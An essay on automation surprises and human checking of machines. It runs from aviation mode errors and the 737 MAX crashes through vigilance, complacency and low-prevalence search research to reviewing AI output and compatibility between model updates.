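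Researchers came to call such events automation surprises, in which the system does something the crew did not command, see or expect. A crash at Bangalore in February 1990, which killed 92 people, involved all three. An A320 on its final approach entered a mode that put its engines at idle and traded height for speed. Pilots could reach that mode in at least three ways. One was to select a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previously selected altitude, and Sarter and Woods believe that this indirect route contributed to the accident. The same action a few seconds earlier would have had a different effect. The crew discovered what had happened only ten seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover.

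Experienced pilots had already worked out for themselves that it was better to leave the route computer alone near the ground, where time was short. Nearly all of those in the simulator set a heading or speed directly on the small control panel instead. The panel modes were easier to keep track of because they generally changed only when the pilot changed them. Newly trained pilots more often used the computer regardless of the situation.

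### Advice on when to fly by hand

Many airlines had told their crews to use as much automation as they could because it flew more precisely and saved fuel. This advice was based on the assumption that more automation meant less work and fewer errors. The advice began to change after a China Airlines Airbus crashed at Nagoya, Japan, in April 1994, killing 264 people. The co-pilot had accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing, and the crew then struggled against the autopilot, which was set to climb.

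The FAA set up a team with foreign regulators and researchers. Its June 1996 report, *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems*, made 51 recommendations. The team found that pilots did not fully understand the modes and differed over whether to use more or less automation when something went wrong. In a widely copied 1997 lecture, Warren VanderBurgh, an instructor at American Airlines, told pilots confused by the computers to step down to a simpler mode or fly by hand. The experienced pilots in the simulator had followed much the same rule.

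The rule assumes that pilots can still fly well by hand. In June 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France Airbus over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was still flyable, but the crew stalled it and did not recognise the stall, and all 228 people on board died. In January 2013 the FAA advised airlines to encourage manual flying when conditions were suitable. This advice has limits because much high-altitude airspace requires an autopilot to hold height accurately, long-haul pilots make few landings, and hand-flying in busy airspace leaves one pilot less time to watch for other aircraft.

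An FAA working group of regulators, airlines, manufacturers and researchers published a longer review, *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, in September 2013. It recommended that airlines give pilots explicit guidance on manual flying and opportunities to practise it. It also found that mode problems persisted. Aviation Week's *Understanding Mode Consequences* notes that the group was still finding pilots who did not know what could follow from selecting certain modes. In July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 had struck a sea wall at San Francisco, killing three people. The pilot believed the autothrottle would keep the aircraft from getting too slow, but it stopped controlling speed when he pulled the power levers to idle in the mode he was using. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed the crew's handling of the approach, and listed the system's complexity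 and its poor description in the manuals as contributing factors.

In an account published by the Flight Safety Foundation, Woods said that researchers had recommended more practice of non-routine situations in the mid-1990s and that the industry still had not taken this seriously. He argued that basic training had become easier while the expertise that pilots build over years was lagging behind. In January 2016, the US Transportation Department's inspector general similarly found that the FAA had no adequate way to check whether airlines were keeping up pilots' manual skills and their ability to monitor the automation. Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, still considered automation surprises a significant safety concern.

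### The Boeing 737 MAX

A320 crews could in principle have learned the aircraft's modes from its manual. The manual for the Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, did not describe the system that caused two crashes.

An electric motor keeps the 737 in balance by adjusting the angle of the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. If the motor runs when it should not, the nose goes up or down. When the nose drops, a pilot's instinct is to pull back on the control column, and on earlier versions this triggered switches that cut power to the motor.

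The MAX had larger engines mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up further when it was already high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the aircraft handle like its predecessors. When a single sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser to lower the nose. A pilot in that situation would normally be pulling back, and the old cutout would have disabled MCAS just when Boeing wanted it to work, so Boeing had the software bypass the cutout while MCAS was active.

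Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee described the consequences in its final report on Lion Air flight 610 (2019). A replacement sensor on the aircraft read 21 degrees too high. On 28 October 2018 the crew of the previous flight felt the nose drop repeatedly and, with a third pilot in the cockpit, turned off the stabiliser motor using two switches on the central console. They landed safely. The captain wrote afterwards that the speed trim system, an older feature he knew that also moves the stabiliser by itself, had been running in the wrong direction, but the new system had caused the movement.

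The next crew did not use the switches. The captain raised the nose with the electric trim buttons on his control column more than 20 times. MCAS stopped each time, then started again about five seconds after he released the buttons. He then handed control to the co-pilot, who made shorter corrections, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

Boeing held that crews did not need to know about MCAS because the runaway stabiliser checklist already covered the fault. The crew on 28 October had shown that the checklist's remedy worked. But the checklist was for a stabiliser that moved continuously without command, and MCAS moved it in bursts. The remedy was still correct, but the condition for using it no longer matched what the crew would see. The faulty sensor also set off a vibrating stall warning and messages that the speed and height readings disagreed, each with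 its own checklist.

The safety assessment had also assumed that a crew would recognise the fault and react within about four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, which is about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and 2.5 degrees in a full burst of just over nine seconds. The US House transport committee reported in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic. The NTSB found in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019) that Boeing's simulator tests moved the stabiliser without reproducing the faulty sensor, so the test pilots dealt with that one problem without the other alarms.

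Boeing and the FAA told airlines about the hazard within two weeks of the Lion Air crash. They reminded crews to turn off the stabiliser motor at the switches, and in a later message Boeing described MCAS by name. On 10 March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 turned the motor off. By then the stabiliser had moved far enough to push the nose down, and the engines were still at take-off power. The aircraft was going too fast for the pilots to turn the hand wheel that moves the stabiliser. They switched the motor on again, MCAS moved the stabiliser again, and all 157 people on board died.

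The Ethiopian investigators' final report (2022) attributes the accident to MCAS acting on a false sensor reading. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause but objected that the investigators had given too little attention to the crew's control of speed and to how the airline had prepared its pilots after the first crash. The two positions are compatible. The corrected advice gave the right action, but carrying it out depended on also keeping the speed down, and the crew had only minutes to do both while several alarms were going.

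### Who decides what pilots must relearn

Pilots of large airliners need a type rating, which qualifies them to fly one type of aircraft. Every 737 from the 1960s to the MAX falls under the same rating. When a new variant arrives, a pilot who already flies the type takes differences training, which covers only what has changed. In the United States, an FAA panel called a Flight Standardization Board sets the required training at one of five levels. It compares the variants using information from the manufacturer and test flights by pilots who know the older one.

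| Level | Typical training for pilots of the older variant |
|---|---|
| A | Reading, such as a bulletin or revised manual pages |
| B | A computer-based course or lecture |
| C | Practice on a device that reproduces particular systems |
| D | Practice of manoeuvres on a more capable device |
| E | A full flight simulator or the aircraft, usually with a new type rating |

The FAA chose level B training for pilots moving to the MAX from the previous generation, so they needed no simulator time. Boeing had strong reasons to want that result. According to the House committee, it had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training.

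The board made its decision using outdated information about the aircraft. Boeing had first described MCAS as working only in rare high-speed manoeuvres, with a limit of 0.6 degrees. Engineers later extended it to lower speeds, including those just after take-off, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The FAA staff who set the training did not learn of these changes. In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX had asked them to leave MCAS out of the training material, and they agreed. He found out about the wider range that November but did not correct them. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022.

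Even without deception, the procedure had a weakness, because it tests for differences that pilots can feel and MCAS existed to remove one. Test pilots flying normal manoeuvres with a working sensor would notice nothing, since the old habit failed only when the sensor did. To find the problem, the board would have had to ask which of the pilots' learned reactions would no longer work after a fault.

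The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after 20 months on the ground. MCAS now compares two sensors, acts only once each time the wing's angle becomes too steep, and cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilot can counteract with the column. Pilots had to train in a full flight simulator and practise a revised checklist. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can operate a safety-critical function without a crew command.

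The general advice to crews also changed. The FAA's *Flightpath Management*, a circular of November 2022, recommends that airlines have policies on manual flying, managing automated systems, and monitoring by the pilot who isn't flying. Under the circular, pilots remain responsible for the aircraft's path, speed and height in every mode, and they should check the path itself, as the crew of Air Inter 148 needed to. The circular is guidance, so airlines may follow other methods, and it came 26 years after the first FAA report on the subject.

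### What AI products share with aircraft

Chatbots have modes in the same sense. Thinking may be on or off, web search may be available or not, and memory of earlier conversations may influence the answer. Switching thinking on, for instance, removes most of the reversal curse. A user who learned a rule in one setting can therefore commit a mode error in another, and may have fewer cues than the Air Inter crew, who could have told the two modes apart by whether the number in the window had a decimal point. AI companies could also make the state visible, as Airbus did with two extra zeros. Users can copy the pilots' rule of thumb by checking an answer against their own rough estimate, which does not require knowing the mode.

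The 54 complaints about rejected entries are the closest aviation parallel to a workplace where colleagues use different model versions. The aircraft software made these mistakes easier to notice because it rejected wrongly formatted entries, whereas a language model will usually accept an instruction written for its predecessor and produce something plausible.

AI has no close equivalent to aviation's institutions. Regulators certify each aircraft variant and can ground it, but no comparable body compares a new chatbot with the old one and decides what its users must relearn. Most users have no qualification that could lapse. Airlines had years to prepare for a new variant, whereas AI companies sometimes change a model unannounced. Investigators could reconstruct the Air Inter autopilot's behaviour because the same settings in the same conditions gave the same result. A language model may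 give different answers to the same question, so a single failure is weaker evidence about how it will behave next time.

It is also unclear whether AI users benefit from learning how their tool works, as pilots are supposed to. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people with little experience of AI writing assistants to write a cover letter with one. One group watched a video that explained only how to use the assistant, and the other watched a video that also explained how it works. The researchers planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some of the assistant's suggestions and expected the second group to catch more of them. That group understood the system better and found it easier to use, but their letters contained more errors. Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the assistant made people trust it too much. The effect may not be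 stable, since a preliminary study with eight people had found the opposite, and grammar mistakes are much less serious than an aircraft going into a dive.

Sarter and Woods had seen a related problem in the simulator, where some pilots could recite how the autothrottle worked but did not apply that knowledge during the aborted take-off. They proposed that pilots practise handling the automation in situations where it causes trouble. For an AI user, that would mean working through examples in which the current model fails, and someone would have to collect new examples after each release.

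## What experiments show about checking a machine that is usually right

Sarter and Woods wanted pilots to practise handling failures, but that helps only after somebody has noticed a failure. Bainbridge had already argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that people are badly suited to noticing them. She wrote about process industries such as chemical manufacturing, where designers automated whatever they knew how to and left the operator the rest, mainly watching the automatic system and taking control when it failed.

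Bainbridge's argument drew on research into watchkeeping. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth, a psychologist studying the problems of British radar operators, had volunteers watch a pointer move in steps around a blank dial and report the occasional double step. Within half an hour they began to miss more of them. Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. An alarm is therefore needed, and someone has to notice if it fails. Requiring operators to keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

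Even an alert operator would have trouble confirming that the computer's decisions are right, because the plant uses the computer to make some decisions better or faster than he can. He cannot repeat the calculation in time, so he can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," Bainbridge wrote. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar illness is in a similar position, except that the answer stays on the screen while she checks it elsewhere.

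### Automation complacency

The first experimental evidence that a machine's steady record reduces people's checking came from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people used a desktop flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The routine caught a constant share of malfunctions for some people, while for others it alternated between a low share and a high one every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were catching about a third of the malfunctions it missed, compared with about four-fifths in the other group.

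When participants only had to look for malfunctions, they caught them very efficiently, regardless of changes in the routine's reliability. Automation complacency, the reduced checking of a machine that has been reliable so far, appeared only when other work competed for their attention. Office workers are usually in that situation, for example when they read an AI summary with their email open in another window. Some of the Americans surveyed by Kelley and colleagues described the same decline in checking.

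Checking a machine less often as it proves reliable may not be a mistake. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that someone with several jobs to do ought to look less often at the one that rarely goes wrong. A missed failure shows that a person checked too little only if a sensible schedule of checks would have caught it.

A person who has stopped following a machine is also slow to take over from it. Mica Endsley, an engineer, attributes this to a loss of situation awareness, meaning an understanding of what is going on and what it implies. In 1995 she and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions with an expert system at one of five levels of automation. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, summarises them as follows:

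| Level | Who decides and acts |
|---|---|
| None | The human does both |
| Decision support | The human does both, and the system suggests |
| Consensual AI | The system does both, with the human's agreement |
| Monitored AI | The system does both unless the human vetoes it |
| Full automation | The system does both, and the human does nothing |

Endsley and Kiris found that when an expert system failed, people who had worked under full automation took longer to decide for themselves and understood the situation less well. They attributed this to the change from working out a problem to watching the system's solution. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, a later paper by Endsley and David Kaber, reports that people benefited most from a machine that carried out the actions for them, but only while it worked. When it failed, the same arrangement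 harmed their recovery.

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 experiments on automation in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). With more automation, people did better at routine work and had a lighter workload, but they were less aware of what was happening and did worse when the automation failed. These harms were most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to choosing what to do. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such pooled results can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they consider fundamentally different from simple laboratory tasks.

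### Why people miss rare errors

A reliable machine's errors are also hard to catch because they are rare, and people tend to miss rare things even when looking for them. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with a simulated airport baggage screening task. Searchers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

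Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer, into the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists at a large teaching hospital over nine months. This raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing an added case. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 images in one sitting, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic. The radiologists knew that the second reading was a study, which could also have affected the results, but people would normally try harder for real patients.

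The best-supported explanation for why people miss rare targets is that they demand more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence (a shift of 1.8 standard deviations), while their ability to tell targets from other things hardly changed. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. The true effect is probably smaller, because small studies reported the largest shifts and fewer than half of the eligible results came with enough data to include. Even so, a radiologist who dismisses a faint shadow would have to act on weaker suspicions and accept more false alarms to do better, since looking at it longer would not help.

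In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) favour a different cause. They had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of images and tracked when their attention drifted. If mind wandering is the main cause, breaks and shorter sessions would help more than requiring less evidence before reporting a target. Both causes can also operate together.

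The rarity of each type of target matters separately from how rare targets are overall. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of trials from a phone game in which players screen airport baggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time and 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A reader of AI output also looks for many kinds of error at once, such as wrong dates, invented quotations and missing exceptions, and each kind may be extremely rare even if errors as a whole are not.

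### What vigilance costs

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School calculated what employers would have to pay people to check an AI's work carefully, and found that the amount rises as the AI improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* calls this the human-AI contracting paradox.

1. The employer cannot see how carefully a reviewer reads. It sees only whether the finished work is right, so it pays for correct answers.
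2. Careful reading changes the result only when the AI has made an error.
3. The reviewer's expected gain from care is therefore the AI's error rate × the share of errors that care catches × the pay for a correct answer.
4. Care is worth the reviewer's while only if that gain exceeds the effort, so the pay must be at least the cost of the effort ÷ (error rate × share caught).

Suppose a reviewer who reads carefully spends 40 cents' worth of effort per answer and catches 80% of errors, and each missed error costs the employer $200. These numbers are invented.

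| AI's error rate | Loss that careful review prevents, per answer | Pay per correct answer that makes care worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $16.00 | $5 |
| 2% | $3.20 | $25 |
| 0.5% | $0.80 | $100 |

Careful review is worth more than 40 cents in every row, so the reviewer and the employer together would always gain from it. But at an error rate of 2%, the employer would have to pay $25 to prevent a loss of $3.20. A sensible employer would drop the review and accept the errors, delay adopting the better AI, or even choose a worse AI that kept the staff alert.

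Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proved that more sophisticated pay schemes based only on accuracy do not remove the problem. If pay is proportional to correct answers, the minimum pay needed to keep a reviewer checking rises in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. For a reviewer who is indifferent to risk, the minimum under any such scheme rises at least with the logarithm of 1/p. When errors fall from 10% to 0.5%, the first minimum becomes 20 times as high and the lower bound on the second becomes 2.3 times as high. Both continue to rise as the AI improves.

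The result depends on the employer being unable to fine the reviewer. In the 2% row, a flat wage plus a $25 fine for each missed error would give the reviewer the same reason to read carefully and cost the employer about 50 cents per answer. Few employees would accept such a contract. The model also leaves out professional pride, fear of dismissal and concern for the people an error would hurt, which matter a great deal to a nurse or an auditor.

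Reviewers seem to behave roughly as the model predicts. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés and gave some of the recruiters AI recommendations of differing quality. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and assessed the résumés less accurately than those with the worse one.

### Nurses' double checks

Hospitals have long tried to increase vigilance by adding a second person. In an independent double check, one nurse prepares a medicine and another uses the prescription to work out separately what the patient should receive. They compare results only at the end. Many hospitals required two nurses for whole categories of medicine, such as every injection or everything given to a child.

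The benefit of having two nurses check medicines has been hard to show. In a trial on Australian hospital wards that Kruse and colleagues published in 1992, nurses working alone made 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines and pairs made 2.12, so working in pairs prevented one error for about every 1,160 medicines. Koyama and colleagues (2020) reviewed 13 studies in *Effectiveness of Double Checking to Reduce Medication Administration Errors* and found too little evidence to say that two nurses make fewer errors or do less harm than one.

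One reason is that nurses seldom do the check as designed. Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations Between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors*, sent observers to follow nurses at an Australian children's hospital. Of 3,563 doses that required a double check, 36 received an independent one. For more than 92%, the first nurse told the second what to expect, for example by reading out the dose and asking for confirmation. Errors were about as common after these checks as after incomplete ones or none. When nurses chose to ask for a second check that the rules did not require, the odds of an error were about 29% lower. Nurses who ask may be more careful in general, so the request itself may not have caused the difference. Still, the pattern fits the idea that checks work better when somebody has a reason for them.

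The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American non-profit, promoted independent double checks in the early 2000s. In 2013 it warned that hospitals were misusing them and relying on them too much. It now recommends only a few, for selected high-risk drugs such as chemotherapy and for the most vulnerable patients, and considers even these weaker than measures such as barcode scanning.

Asking a chatbot to confirm its own answer is like asking a nurse who has just been told the dose.

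### From radar screens to AI text

In Mackworth's experiment, a volunteer who was not looking when the pointer gave its signal missed it for good. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts this with medical screening, where the image stays until the viewer chooses to go to the next. AI text also stays until the reader moves on, so the half-hour limit on watching a dial does not carry over directly. Evans's radiologists had unlimited time and still missed 30% of the cancers, which shows that time alone is not enough.

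Unlike the radiologists, readers of text can skip the introduction and go straight to the dose, and they can look up a claim instead of relying on their own eyes. But a reader who does not know the correct date cannot spot a wrong one by looking at it, whereas a baggage screener can recognize a gun by sight.

Caruso and colleagues found that searchers shifted their standards much more when they learned after each image whether they had been right. Chatbot users seldom find out so quickly, so the laboratory figures may exaggerate how much they miss. Without feedback, people in some sorting tasks shift the other way and count more things as belonging to a category when it becomes rare. A reader of nearly perfect AI text might likewise begin to flag harmless phrases.

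People still miss many errors in AI output, according to experiments reported in 2026. In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They often lowered their agreement with a bad rating without changing their own rating. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort or when they had a favourable attitude towards AI.

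The type of help also matters. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for judging AI-generated answers: the source document, passages selected from it, and an explanation written by another language model. People with the explanation missed more errors. They did not report trusting it more than the other aids, but they trusted the AI that had written the answers more. The passages only supplied information, while the explanation recommended a verdict. Onnasch and colleagues had found that automation starts to do harm when it moves from supplying information to recommending a decision.

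People can also rely on AI too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) asked West Point cadets and members of the public to identify something, showed them AI advice, and let them change their minds. The public followed wrong advice at a rate of 9% and the cadets at 3.9%, but both groups more often rejected correct advice. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study in which radiologists used an AI tool that was more accurate than about three-quarters of them. On average, they did no better with it than without it. They gave its predictions too little weight.

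In both cases people had formed their own opinion, or could easily form one, before they took the machine's advice. Office workers who receive a finished draft usually have no opinion to defend, and disagreeing means extra work. This would explain why people were complacent in the labelling experiment and the cadets were stubborn, although no experiment here compares the two arrangements.

Time limits affect even reviewers who mean to be thorough. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on patent examiners, who are allowed fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. Naito's model, which he has not fitted to data, treats the review load as the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs. If that load grows by 30% a year, doubling the staff delays the overload by only 2.6 years. A more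 accurate AI does not help if people respond by producing many more documents that need approval.

### Remedies that have worked, and some that have not

People miss targets more often when the targets are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists attempts to counter this by making people search more thoroughly. Researchers forced searchers to wait before answering, showed the two halves of each image one after the other, and used an eye tracker to point out areas a searcher had not looked at. None of these removed the effect, and adding a second searcher gave mixed results. A general rule to slow down and look carefully therefore has little experimental support.

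*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of the remedies Wolfe's group tried helped people find more targets. Searchers saw short bursts of images in which targets were common and learned whether they had been right, but this also raised false alarms. Planting known targets among the ordinary images works better. Becker and colleagues planted 50, which in one experiment raised the share of real targets that people found from 68% to about 76%, with no significant increase in false alarms.

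Planting targets did not help people find other kinds of target. In another experiment, people searched for both a T and an O among similar letters. When every planted target was a T, people became much better at finding real Ts (an effect of 0.82 standard deviations) but no better at finding Os. The planted targets directed people's eyes towards similar shapes but did not make them search more of the display. Airport security already uses a similar method. Software adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, tells the screener at once that it was fake, and records whether the screener caught it.

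Planted errors also solve the pay problem, according to Yin and colleagues. With the invented figures from the table above, the employer could plant an error in 5% of the answers and pay a $10 bonus for each one caught. A careful reviewer would earn an extra 40 cents per answer on average, enough to make up for the effort, whatever the AI's error rate. The planted errors have to resemble real ones. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes that reviewers have already corrected, but Becker's results imply that reviewers trained on these would look for the model's old mistakes.

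Bainbridge had warned against making a computer fail more often on purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers afterwards which errors were planted, as the airport system does, preserves some of that trust. Planting errors also takes time that could go to other checks. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did no better at detecting cancer than having a second person read the images. A person working alone cannot surprise herself with errors she planted, so the method suits teams more than individuals. Varying the machine's reliability helped in the 1993 experiment, but no user of a commercial chatbot controls it.

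Motivation helps somewhat. Searchers who wanted to do well missed fewer rare targets, and so did searchers who were falsely told they were missing many. Larger rewards for rare targets also improved detection in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, though rarity had a stronger effect.

Checklists help when their steps are specific. White and colleagues (2010), in *Checking It Twice*, had nurses use two checklists in a simulated chemotherapy clinic with planted errors. Nurses caught 38% of the errors with the old list and 55% with a new, more specific one. Most of the improvement was in catching mistaken patient identities, where the new list spelled out exactly what to compare. The new list helped little with errors that required clinical judgement.

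The remaining approach is to check fewer cases and choose them better. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) studied people who checked facts with an AI's help and concluded that the best policy was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and send the uncertain ones to people. Adding AI-assisted human review to that division brought almost no further benefit. The policy requires an AI whose stated confidence is a reliable guide to its accuracy. Cachon considers judging when to trust the AI a separate skill from reviewing and repairing its work.

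*Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates when full checking is worthwhile. A reviewer needs 27 minutes to check a short financial brief with nine three-minute lookups, and a missed error wastes ten hours. Full checking saves time on average only if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error, because 27 minutes is 4.5% of ten hours. The researchers tested this with an AI model as the reviewer, so the results are not direct evidence about people. With one lookup of its choice per brief, the model caught 32% of the errors in 25 faulty briefs, about twice what a random choice would have caught. It caught 48% with three lookups and all of them with nine.

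By a rough calculation from those figures, a full check takes 27 minutes and prevents an average loss of 60 minutes per brief if 10% of briefs contain an error. If only 2% do, it prevents a loss of 12 minutes and is no longer worthwhile. The single well-chosen lookup is still worthwhile at that rate, since it takes three minutes and prevents a loss of nearly four, but only because the reviewer has some idea where the errors are.

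## When an update moves the errors, 2019 to 2026

A reviewer who has time for only one lookup per document needs to know where the errors usually are. She learns this by using the tool, but an update can suddenly make that knowledge wrong.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, illustrate the problem with the example of a doctor whose AI system predicts which patients will soon be back in hospital. She enrols those patients in a support programme that helps but is expensive. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes mistakes on the elderly. Unaware of this, the doctor keeps accepting its advice about them.

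As an invented example, suppose she sees 1,000 patients, 200 of them elderly, and carefully reviews every prediction about the younger ones. The old system makes 50 errors, all about younger patients, and she catches them all. The new system makes only 20 errors, but they are all about elderly patients, and she catches none because her rule is still to trust those predictions. She also spends as long as before reviewing the 800 predictions about younger patients, which no longer contain any errors.

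### Compatible updates

The doctor had learned the system's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. Bansal and colleagues borrowed a term from software engineering, where a backward-compatible update still works with older programs. They call an update locally compatible with a user if the new version is right in every case where the user trusts the AI and the old version was right. It is globally compatible if the new version is right in every case the old one got right. A globally compatible update is locally compatible with every user, so a developer does not need to know when each person trusts the AI.

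Few updates meet that standard, so they also defined a compatibility score:

compatibility score = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

Suppose the old version is right on 80 of 100 cases, the new one on 85, and both on 68.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Old version wrong | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

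The score is 68 ÷ 80 = 0.85. The new version makes five fewer errors than the old one, but 12 of its 15 errors are in cases the old version got right. The score also equals the new version's overall accuracy, as it would if the two versions' errors were unrelated. In this example, knowing where the old version failed doesn't help predict where the new one will.

The score can look reassuring when a tool is very accurate. In the doctor's case, the new system is right on 930 of the 950 cases the old system got right, a score of 0.98, even though all 20 of its errors are new. The score also counts every case equally, while the doctor's trouble comes from errors in the cases she had stopped checking. Local compatibility would account for this, but the developer would have to know which cases she trusts.

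### The experiment with Marvin

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of updates in an online game. Paid workers judged whether each of 150 box-like objects was defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. They could accept Marvin's advice or have the right answer computed for them at an opportunity cost. The correct labels were random, so workers couldn't learn to inspect the boxes themselves, only which kinds of boxes Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

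Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16, and computing the answer earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a worker who always accepted would have earned 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object on average, the same as one who always computed. To make money, workers had to learn the error boundary.

At round 75 Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%, in one of three ways:

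- In the same-boundary group, Marvin still erred on the same kind of object, but less often.
- In the compatible group, the errors shrank to a subset of the old ones, such as small blue squares.
- In the incompatible group, Marvin began to make errors on objects it had previously got right.

Workers did better after a compatible update than they would have with the old Marvin. After an incompatible update they did worse than with no update, even though Marvin had become more accurate, because they had to relearn when it made errors.

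Under these payoffs, a short period of relearning can be very costly. In the 100 cases in the table above, a worker who knows the old boundary perfectly accepts advice on the 80 cases the old version gets right and earns $3.20. If she keeps to that rule after the update, she earns $2.72 on 68 of those cases and loses $1.92 on the other 12, leaving 80 cents. If she learned the new boundary perfectly, she would earn $3.40. The update therefore earns her 20 cents if she relearns at once and costs her $2.40 if she does not.

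### Training for compatibility

Ordinary retraining does not protect users from this. Bansal and colleagues trained simple prediction programs on 200 examples and their replacements on 5,000, then averaged the compatibility scores over 500 runs. The replacements were better in all six comparisons.

| What the program predicts | Score with logistic regression | Score with a small neural network |
|---|---|---|
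| Whether a convict will reoffend | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Whether a borrower will fail to repay | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Whether a patient will die in hospital | 0.40 | 0.76 |

A score of 0.40 means the new program got wrong 60% of the cases the old one got right. Going from 200 examples to 5,000 is a drastic update, so these scores may exaggerate how much the errors change between two mature products.

Training adjusts a program to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from the right answers. This number takes no account of what the previous version got right. Bansal and colleagues added a penalty:

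new loss = ordinary loss + λ × ordinary loss on the cases the old version got right

The developer chooses λ. Setting it to 0 gives ordinary training, and at 1 an error on a case the old version got right counts twice as much as any other error. As λ rose, compatibility at first improved with little loss of accuracy, but each further gain reduced accuracy more. Two alternative penalties, which trained the new version to copy the old one's confidence, worked less well because the old version was less accurate and its confidence was unreliable.

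The penalty gives up some accuracy to preserve existing users' habits, so people who start using the tool after the update get lower accuracy without that benefit. Developers could instead teach existing users about the new errors. Bansal and colleagues doubt that this is always practical, because updates may be frequent, change the error boundary in many places at once, or be impossible to summarise in terms that people understand. The same group gave a longer account in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019).

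### Language models lose some right answers too

In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for the same effect in language models. They call a question that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip, and the negative flip rate is one minus the compatibility score. They compared successive versions of openly downloadable models, including Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma, on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. Every update raised average accuracy but also caused negative flips. In the five main comparisons on one set of 500 short programming tasks, the old versions solved between 121 and 296 tasks, and the new versions failed between 17 and 40 of those.

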